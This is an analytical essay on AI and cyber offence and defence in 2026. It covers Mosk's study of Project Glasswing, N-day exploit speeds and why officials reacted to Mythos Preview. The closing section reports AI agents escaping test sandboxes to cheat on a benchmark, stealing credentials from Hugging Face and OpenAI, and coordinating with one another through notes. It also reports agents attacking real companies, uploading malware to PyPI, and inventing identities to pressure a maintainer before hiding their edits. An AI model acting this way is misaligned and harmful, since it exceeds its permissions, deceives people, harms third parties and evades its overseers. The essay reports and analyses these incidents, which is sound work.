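Counting attacks prevents one huge theft from dominating the total. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted the flaws in the software of 13 large American organisations that attackers were known to have exploited within three months of disclosure. The average was about 6.5 a month both before and after April 2026. This is some evidence against a sudden wave of AI-driven attacks on major software. But the count leaves out attackers who got in with a stolen password or a fake job offer, and it doesn't distinguish a flaw that affected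 one victim from a flaw that affected thousands.

None of these figures supports the claim that AI has increased overall attacks or losses, but they do not rule out an effect. An increase in small frauds could easily go unnoticed beside a theft of $6 billion, and attackers may have replaced human labour with AI without attacking more people.

### The offence–defence balance and the patch gap

The offence–defence balance is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, once both have adapted to it. A model that can find a missing security check in a dental practice's software can help both a thief and the software's maker. The maker has the source code, and one repair can protect every practice that installs it, but the thief needs only one flaw the maker missed or one practice that hasn't installed the repair.

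The side that gains first may not be the side that gains once both have adapted. Attackers can switch to a new tool overnight, while a hospital may need months to test an update. Defenders might still be better off a few years later, when software makers have used AI to remove most of the flaws it can find.

Whether attackers or defenders gain depends in large part on the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed. During this time, the fix itself can lead attackers to the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call a flaw in this period an N-day, to distinguish it from a zero-day. Turning a fix into an exploit used to be slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

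Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI could speed up turning a security fix into an exploit. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. It wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Firefox's fixes appear in its public code before they reach users, and the median gap for the fixes tested was 19 days. An attacker with the model could therefore have had an exploit ready more than two weeks before the fixed version came out.

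Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, for a total of $15,700. Axios reported a time of 31 minutes for a Windows exploit, but that figure matches the time the model took to cause its first crash, which falls short of taking control. Xiao and colleagues compared these speeds with Microsoft's automatic update service, which typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of the devices in an organisation and does not force a restart until day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model caused a crash with 13 of those. A company that installs patches in order of these ratings may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

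These results are evidence of capability only. The Firefox exploits ran against one component without the browser's other defences, and the Windows exploits worked only for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, writing exploits was the step that had depended most on scarce expertise, so defenders can no longer count on it to delay attackers by several weeks.

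### Mosk's study of Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. This allowed Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, to measure what happened when defenders got a better model first. He collected records of all 176,384 software flaws added to the main international catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in a Chinese database. For each flaw, he recorded whose product it affected, who found it if anyone was named, and whether attackers were known to have used it.

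He compared 13 Glasswing organisations (the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025, so these firms could not get the model at any point. He used their disclosures to estimate what would have happened to the Glasswing firms without the model.

For example, suppose a Glasswing firm published 30 flaws a month before the programme and 80 afterwards, while Chinese firms' numbers grew by a fifth. Without the model, one would have expected the Glasswing firm to reach 36. Its 80 are about 2.2 times that. Mosk's main equation makes this comparison for all the firms together:

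log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + level for that month + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. Mosk adds 1 to N because some firms have no published flaws in some months, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Using data from the six months before and after the launch, he estimated β at 0.784. The exponential of 0.784 is about 2.19, so disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to those of the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month, on top of the previous average of 29.

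The number of flaws with a high potential impact rose by about 150 percent, and the number that a stranger could exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 to 22 days, so old reports that companies had been holding back do not explain the increase.

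#### How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview

The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They publish far fewer flaws, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government within two days and limits what they may share abroad. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure had changed around the launch. When he tested a false start date a year earlier, the apparent effect disappeared, as it should if the programme caused it. Adding nine Russian firms changed almost nothing, but this is a weak check because they contributed only ten flaws.

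A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gave a much smaller increase of about 40 percent (β = 0.339), with weaker evidence. Mosk had to stop this comparison in May 2026 because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June, so it covers only the first two months, when the effect was still growing. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 or more unnamed organisations that got access at the launch, which would make the effect look smaller. The smaller figure could also mean that large Western firms were finding more flaws with other tools.

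The record of who found the flaws also suggests that the doubling is a better measure of what happened to the firms' software during the programme than of Mythos Preview's effect. The firms' own security teams, which had the model, went from about four published finds per firm each month to 32, the best evidence that it made a difference. But these finds account for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, although independent researchers did not have the model. Most of the extra outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024, who may have used other AI models or been drawn to these products by Glasswing.

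The established researchers behaved differently from the newcomers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code, compared with researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. If they moved because they could no longer compete with the firms' own teams, some of the benefit reached companies without the model. But part of the decline may have started before the launch, since the researchers' monthly figures were already drifting down in 2025.

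#### Repairs kept pace, at least for published flaws

Finding more flaws helps little if nobody has time to fix them. Mosk measured repair times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers and logs the date. Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing the reported flaws, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Before Glasswing, however, these firms had fixed only 28 percent of the reported flaws within 90 days. Linux distributors also kept up, with a median of one day between the publication of a flaw and their fix.

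Both measures leave out flaws that companies have found but not yet published. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 organisations, whereas Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. The public records could be missing a long backlog. Open-source projects clearly have a backlog, since by November they had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

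The study also ends when a fix is published. Mosk could not observe whether anyone installed it, so his results do not cover the patch gap.

#### Attackers used a smaller share of the flaws

In the study, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure before the launch. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

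The round numbers in this example are not Mosk's data. If firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 1.4 percent of them, attackers have used 14 flaws. If firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers exploit 0.5 percent, they have used about 12. The share has fallen by almost two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws has hardly changed.

Similarly, the total number of flaws disclosed by the Glasswing firms rose a great deal, but the number exploited did not change detectably relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Mosk calls this dilution. When a model finds a flaw by reading code, usually no attacker is using it yet, whereas companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack. Adding many model-found flaws therefore lowers the exploited share almost automatically.

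The fall in the share is also less certain than it first appears. It depends on the comparison group and on how long attackers have to act:

| Flaws that attackers had exploited | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| By the time of disclosure | −0.85 points | −0.87 points |
| Within one month | −0.92 points | −0.61 points (could be chance) |
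| Within three months | −0.78 points (could be chance) | −1.24 points |

Only the fall in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public is statistically clear in both comparisons. The comparison with Chinese products is weak here because attacks on them come to light slowly. In the main study period, Mosk had only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers had exploited within three months, against 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. His standard errors may also be too small because there are so few Glasswing firms. He describes the decline as "suggestive rather than established".

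The unchanged count is reassuring in one respect, because publishing more flaws could have helped attackers, and he found no evidence that they exploited the additional ones. They had opportunities, since the new flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones on a standard scale that predicts exploitation. Public exploit code also kept pace with the number of flaws, compared with the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers may have lacked the capacity to use more flaws.

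But at 6.5 exploited flaws a month, six months would produce about 39, a number small enough that chance alone could easily move it anywhere from 27 to 51 if the attacks were independent. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

Mosk writes in his abstract that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is literally true of flaws that nobody had exploited, but readers may take it to mean that defenders prevented attacks. Showing that would require a fall in the number of zero-days, and the number did not fall. Mosk acknowledges this in the body of the study, and notes that a fall might take time to appear because most of the zero-days that attackers used in mid-2026 were probably developed before the launch.

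### Why many experts expect attackers to gain first

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Fifty-seven percent expected AI to shift the offence–defence balance towards attackers in the near term, and 88 percent expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for cyber defence. Both can be true, because AI can strengthen both sides while helping attackers more. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly say the advantage may move to attackers until defenders deploy AI on a comparable scale.

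The respondents worried most about the speed of attacks, the lower skill they require and their volume. In their written answers, most expected AI to produce more and faster attacks on poorly defended infrastructure, and few expected entirely new kinds of attack. Anthropic's cases from 2026 largely fit that expectation.

The survey measures informed opinion, not what has happened. The Institute for Security and Technology approached people with relevant experience, so the sample does not represent all security specialists, and many respondents had worked mainly in defence or diplomacy. The institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. Respondents answered months before Mosk published his results.

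Those results might not have changed many minds. Mosk studied some of the world's richest technology companies during months when they had a better model than their attackers. The experts were thinking partly of water companies and local hospitals, which may have no security team. Microsoft's repairs protect such a hospital too, but only once the hospital installs them.

The study also covers only one way into a network, through software flaws. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or keys, the Russian group relied mainly on tricking people into approving a login, and the Binance thieves used fake job interviews. Repairing twice as many flaws would have done little to stop any of these. Defenders could be gaining in the search for software flaws while attackers gain by other methods, and neither Mosk's figures nor Anthropic's cases can show which effect is larger.

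Mosk expects the defenders' lead to depend on how soon attackers get comparable models. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and factory controllers often accept updates only during fixed maintenance periods. The owners of these machines may be the first to suffer when open-weight models catch up, because every published fix would then help attackers find the flaw before the owners can install the fix.

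## Why cyber attacks persuaded officials when earlier warnings had not

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation that aimed to leave American companies largely free of regulation, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 18 days later. By early May, the administration was discussing whether the government should review the most powerful models before release. Trump's officials had once mocked this idea, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

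Those officials had heard many warnings about AI before. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that suited it.

### Officials moved before outsiders had published any tests

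The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large banks on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. AISI did not publish its test of the model until 13 April, according to *The Mythos Boomerang*, and Mozilla announced its fixes for 271 Firefox bugs after that.

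Vice President JD Vance also called the heads of the leading AI companies. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* dates a call by Vance and Bessent to about a week before the announcement, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* dates Vance's call to about two weeks after it, so there may have been two calls.

At first, officials had only what Anthropic and its partners told them. An Anthropic official confirmed to The Hill that the company had briefed senior officials before the release (*Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert*, 2026). *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says that large companies with early access warned the administration that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that officials then showed interest in clamping down. There is no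 public record of what the companies said in private or how much weight each official gave it.

### What officials said had changed their minds

Vance gave one of the most specific reasons when he told the company heads on a call that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments were not equipped to handle. A White House briefing had helped to alarm him, according to people familiar with the call cited in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal article (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026). Fourteen months earlier, in Paris, he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

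In May, Bessent described "a step change in the power of one large language model" and expected other companies to follow, according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*. He also said his meeting with the banks had been "less dramatic" than it seemed at the time.

Dean Ball, who helped write the 2025 Action Plan and had since left the White House, told The Hill that people in the administration were realising that AI had not plateaued, though some of them had predicted the previous summer that it would. If he is right, Mythos Preview changed their view of how fast AI was improving as well as of hacking.

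Sacks changed his mind only in part. Leicht and Phillips-Robins quote him conceding that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". But he also said on a podcast that he did not think the model was an existential threat, as long as people used such tools to strengthen their defences. He saw hacking as a different kind of danger from those he had dismissed, so he could acknowledge it without admitting that the earlier warnings had been right.

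These statements are better evidence of how officials wanted to explain themselves than of what changed their minds. It is more comfortable to attribute a reversal to changes in the technology than to admit ignoring warnings or responding to banks' worries. None of the officials mentioned an outside test in these remarks.

### Claims that nobody has substantiated in public

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of the most advanced models before release.

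Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave a milder account in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive systems and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. In the dental practice example, this would be equivalent to spotting the missing check, whereas Warner's account would be equivalent to stealing the bills. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

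Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, warned against taking the senator literally. The results remain secret, but Joshi inferred that they must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out such caveats. By then, people on social media were claiming that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the government was testing its own networks.

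More than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote to the government that month to object to restrictions on the Mythos models, which they called "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were not responding to Warner, and their letter does not show that his account was wrong, but it suggests that other models might have found some of the same weaknesses.

Representative Lou Correa made a similar claim in May. After a closed briefing by Anthropic, he said the tool had easily broken into his bank account, according to Politico's *What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington*. It is unclear whether he saw a live attack, a staged demonstration or something else.

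Warner's public statement came two months after officials began to change course, so it can't have caused the change. Rudd may have told the administration earlier, but there is no public record of when he did or what effect it had. The two episodes do show that vivid claims reached legislators through briefings that outsiders could not check.

### Six explanations, and what each would lead one to expect

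Most people who have offered explanations did so in passing while arguing for a policy, so several of the predictions below are inferences from what they wrote.

One explanation is that outsiders could check claims about hacking, but the timing of officials' reaction counts against it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that Mythos shifted AI risk "from theory to reality for many", and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that hacking ability is easier to observe and measure than biological ability. However, officials reacted before independent results came out, when nearly all the flaws were still secret. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had still not announced many of them because "only a small fraction have been fixed" (Fortune (2026)).

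The explanation is stronger if it includes private checks. A company with early access could run the model on its own code and see whether the flaws it found were real, and officials could then ask that company about the results. Public checks may have mattered later. Mozilla's technology chief told the Washington Post about his team's "vertigo" on seeing the results, in an article which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). By then, the White House had already asked its national cyber director to coordinate a response.

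Others point to the power of the likely victims. Leicht and Phillips-Robins trace the first shift to warnings from major companies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models by raising concerns with the White House. On this view, officials respond to people who can reach them, so a danger to banks should get more attention than an equal danger to people with no lobbyists. But Vance's examples were a small-town bank, a hospital and a water plant, none of which is powerful. He may have had them in mind all along, or chosen them because they sound more sympathetic than a large bank.

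A third group of writers emphasises that governments already knew how to deal with hacking. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, notes that cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, and that organisations already have ways to share warnings about them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that Mythos was "in some ways, easy to deal with", because defenders might need only a few weeks of early access to repair their software. If this familiarity was the deciding factor, we would expect officials to have taken up the risks that some agency was already responsible for.

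Existing institutions made a quick response possible, but the response was disorderly. The administration had been weakening one of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. It had lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Two weeks after the announcement, the agency still had no access to Mythos Preview. Ball said the administration "was not prepared to deal with this", and Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fighting over who should be in charge.

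The fourth explanation is that hacking suited the politics of national security and competition with China. A senior Pentagon official, Paul Lyons, called Mythos "a watershed moment" that would change warfare (MeriTalk). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told GZERO Media that America's willingness to hold back a model depended on China being several months behind. At the time, Epoch AI estimated the gap at about seven months, and Amodei guessed six to twelve. If this explanation is right, officials should have responded most to threats from rival states, and been most willing to restrict a model when they thought America had a comfortable lead.

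But competition with China had also been Sacks's main argument against regulation, so it could lead officials to support or oppose it. In 2025 Leicht had doubted that people worried about loss of control could win over Congress by calling their cause "security". He expected legislators to ask what the difference was, and thought "security sounds great to Republicans" would not satisfy them.

AI companies also stood to gain from the alarm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Woodward and Rogoyski make a broader charge, which they call speculative. They argue that developers need huge investments to train models that competitors can soon match, and so have reason to mix product announcements with "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". If they are right, alarm should follow a company's publicity more closely than its model's ability.

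Anthropic gained politically. In February, after the company refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, Trump wrote that it was putting American lives at risk. Amodei visited the White House on 17 April, and four days later Trump said the company was "shaping up" and could be of great use. But the alarm also hurt Anthropic. In June the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to switch them off for every customer for more than two weeks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's own "fear mongering" for this. The company may have miscalculated, but the episode makes it harder to see the whole affair as a successful sales campaign.

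The remarks by Ball and Bessent suggest a sixth explanation, that the pace of progress surprised officials. If so, they would have reacted to a sudden jump in AI ability but paid much less attention to gradual improvement that reached the same level.

### Testing the explanations on other cases

If something was equally true of Mythos Preview and another case, it cannot by itself explain why officials reacted more strongly to Mythos.

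| Does it explain the stronger reaction to Mythos? | Compared with biological misuse | Compared with GTG-1002 | Compared with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could check the claims | Yes | Partly | No |
| The likely victims were powerful | Partly | Partly | No |
| Defences already existed | Yes | No | No |
| National security and China | No | No | No |
| AI companies gained | Partly | Partly | Partly |
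| Surprise at the pace of progress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts are inferences from very few cases, which also differ in ways the table leaves out. Surprise best explains why officials changed course in April 2026, but it does not explain why they worried about hacking in particular. The other explanations are more useful for that.

#### Biological misuse

In 2025, AI companies added safeguards to stop people from using their models to make biological weapons. SecureBio, which tests models for this danger, notes that some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse risky biology questions. Hersman cites a benchmark study in which frontier models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but no official is known to have summoned bankers over that result.

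Cyber attacks persuaded officials in good part because biological risk is harder to check. As Hersman points out, the virology benchmark measured knowledge, and a person with the right knowledge still has to get materials, use laboratory equipment and make the procedure work. SecureBio therefore expects no single clear line between a safe model and a dangerous one. A model that breaks into a test computer has done more or less what a criminal would do, whereas nobody could responsibly give an equally complete demonstration of a biological attack.

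Existing defences also explain much of the difference, because an official alarmed about biological threats would have had fewer useful instructions to give than one alarmed about cyber attacks. A software company can repair a flaw in days or weeks, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that vaccines, stockpiles and safer buildings take far longer. Hersman found no established channels for government and AI companies to share information about biological threats. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary, and American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA do not bind the whole private market.

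The power of the victims explains less, since an epidemic would also threaten bankers and senators. But a bank is responsible for its own computers and employs people to secure them, while no company is responsible for the nation's immunity to a new virus. This may be why banks and software makers raised urgent concerns with the government about Mythos, and no comparable group did the same about biology.

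National security does not explain the difference, because biological weapons are as much a national security matter as hacking. The 2025 Action Plan covered both and proposed firmer measures for biology. The evidence for commercial gain as an explanation is mixed. A company can earn a reputation for responsibility by warning of either danger, but it can also sell a hacking model to defenders, and biology had no equivalent of Project Glasswing.

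Surprise could also explain why cyber attacks persuaded officials when earlier warnings had not. Models became better at biology over several generations, and SecureBio's combined index of their scores rises clearly, but no single release stands out as Mythos did in cybersecurity. A sudden jump in biology might have alarmed officials just as much.

#### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is evidence against the idea that China's involvement or powerful victims persuaded officials. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used an American model against banks and government agencies, whereas Mythos Preview was not known to have attacked anyone. Yet Trump signed an order targeting state regulation of AI that December, and the White House published its hands-off framework in March.

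Existing defences do not explain the difference either, because the same cyber agencies and laws existed in November and in April. Outside checks explain a little of it. In November, the evidence that Claude had done most of the work in the attack came from Anthropic's own records, and other companies could not repeat the attack to check. In April, dozens of organisations could try the new model on their own software.

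Because of that access, part of the argument about powerful victims may still hold. Both cases involved large companies and banks, but in April many of them had used the model themselves and had a direct interest in what happened next. Anthropic had already stopped the GTG-1002 campaign when it told the public, while the flaws that Mythos found were still in widely used software. The government also had to decide who should have the model. Officials may find it easier to ignore a problem that a company reports as solved.

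Anthropic could improve its reputation with both announcements, but it was holding back a product that customers wanted only in April, so commercial gain explains some of the difference. Surprise explains more, because the Chinese group had put a known ability to a new use, with a model already on sale and mostly ordinary tools.

The GTG-1002 campaign may still have prepared officials to believe Anthropic five months later. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the campaign and the restrictions of June 2026 as parts of the same strategic problem. But Vance, Bessent and Sacks did not mention the campaign in the public remarks described above, so we can only guess whether it influenced them.

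#### GPT-5.5

At the end of April 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyber attacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out (Willison (2026)), yet it caused much less alarm.

AISI had checked both models, and both developers were American. The potential victims and the agencies that would have to protect them were also the same, so none of these factors can explain the difference. Epoch AI's later analysis suggests that GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker, which may explain part of it, but officials did not have that analysis at the time.

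The companies presented their models differently. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 as a model for "complex, real-world work", such as writing code, doing research and making spreadsheets. Anthropic had said its model was too dangerous to release. The contrast supports the idea that publicity shaped the reaction, though it does not show that Anthropic was insincere. A company that withholds a product also gives up revenue, so officials could reasonably have taken the decision as a sign that Anthropic believed its own warning.

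Publicity alone did not persuade officials. In 2019 OpenAI worried that GPT-2, which could only generate text, was "too dangerous to release", as the Cato Institute recalls, but Washington did not begin reviewing new models as a result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic still released it to the public in February 2026, and the White House published its hands-off framework the following month. The company had the same commercial interests in February as in April, but in February it did not yet have a model that could reliably turn the flaws it found into working attacks.

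GPT-5.5 also came after Mythos, when officials had already decided that such models were dangerous, so it gave them less reason to change their minds again. Ramkumar and colleagues report that the administration still wanted to address the risks of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised version, along with those of Mythos. In June, it temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing a newer model to the public because of similar fears. Surprise and publicity could each explain why officials reacted differently to Mythos and GPT-5.5, and this comparison is not enough to separate their effects.

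#### Two warnings in the same document

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview contained another warning, which received far less attention from officials. In one test, the model broke free of its restrictions and sent a researcher an unexpected email. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urged policymakers to consider what a capable model might do when it had a difficult goal and weakly enforced limits, as well as what a criminal might ask it to do.

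Anthropic warned about hacking and loss of control at the same time and about the same model, so surprise at the model's power and distrust of the company's motives should have affected both warnings. But Vance, Bessent and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who compared the proposed reviews to drug approval, all spoke about attacks or software vulnerabilities. Banks could look for flaws in their own systems, and the government could tell them to install fixes. Nobody had a similar test or fix for a model that might escape its operators' control. Anthropic had also given hacking as its reason for withholding the model, so officials may have followed the company's emphasis.

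## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview escaping its restrictions in a test, but officials showed little interest. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By late September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI had also disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked real people or organisations, and no person had ordered any of the attacks, including the one on Hugging Face.

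### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 repaired flaws, in a test environment (a sandbox) that it had tried to seal off from the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its commercial products, as is usual in such tests.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build an exploit by itself. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions and went looking for them. On 8 July they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied the sandbox with software. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public web and shared them on a message board they had improvised. Between 11 and 13 July,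 agents ran their own code on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, took more credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity in its own network, where agents had got into its cloud systems and read 956 stored keys, passwords and other secrets. Investigators tracing that activity found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

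OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team saw one do so around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the software service on 4 July, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

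OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents seem to have cheated mostly on tasks they were failing to solve honestly.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) stressed that no model it was about to release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part and was already on sale, though with safeguards that the test version lacked.

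### Internet connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three break-ins, all during tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

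- The invented target in one test had the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The software stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get into more of that company's systems.
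- An unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic could at first reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. Its search had also missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. In its fuller assessment of 9 September, Anthropic said it found this break-in in August while preparing records for METR's planned independent investigation. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

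In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test, again after a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's systems. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

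Google disclosed three more cases in September and said its model had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company's systems. Willison (2026) points out that Google had known about the cases since July and disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google had not thought them worth announcing because the model had done no harm. Other developers may have kept similar cases private for the same reason, so the public list is probably incomplete.

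### AISI's agents and the open-source maintainer

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and then reviewed them. In ten of the 122 runs, which involved seven models, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds.

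In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with any agent on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

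AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because people were alert. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving anyone, because nobody had thought they needed to be told.

### Claude on real websites

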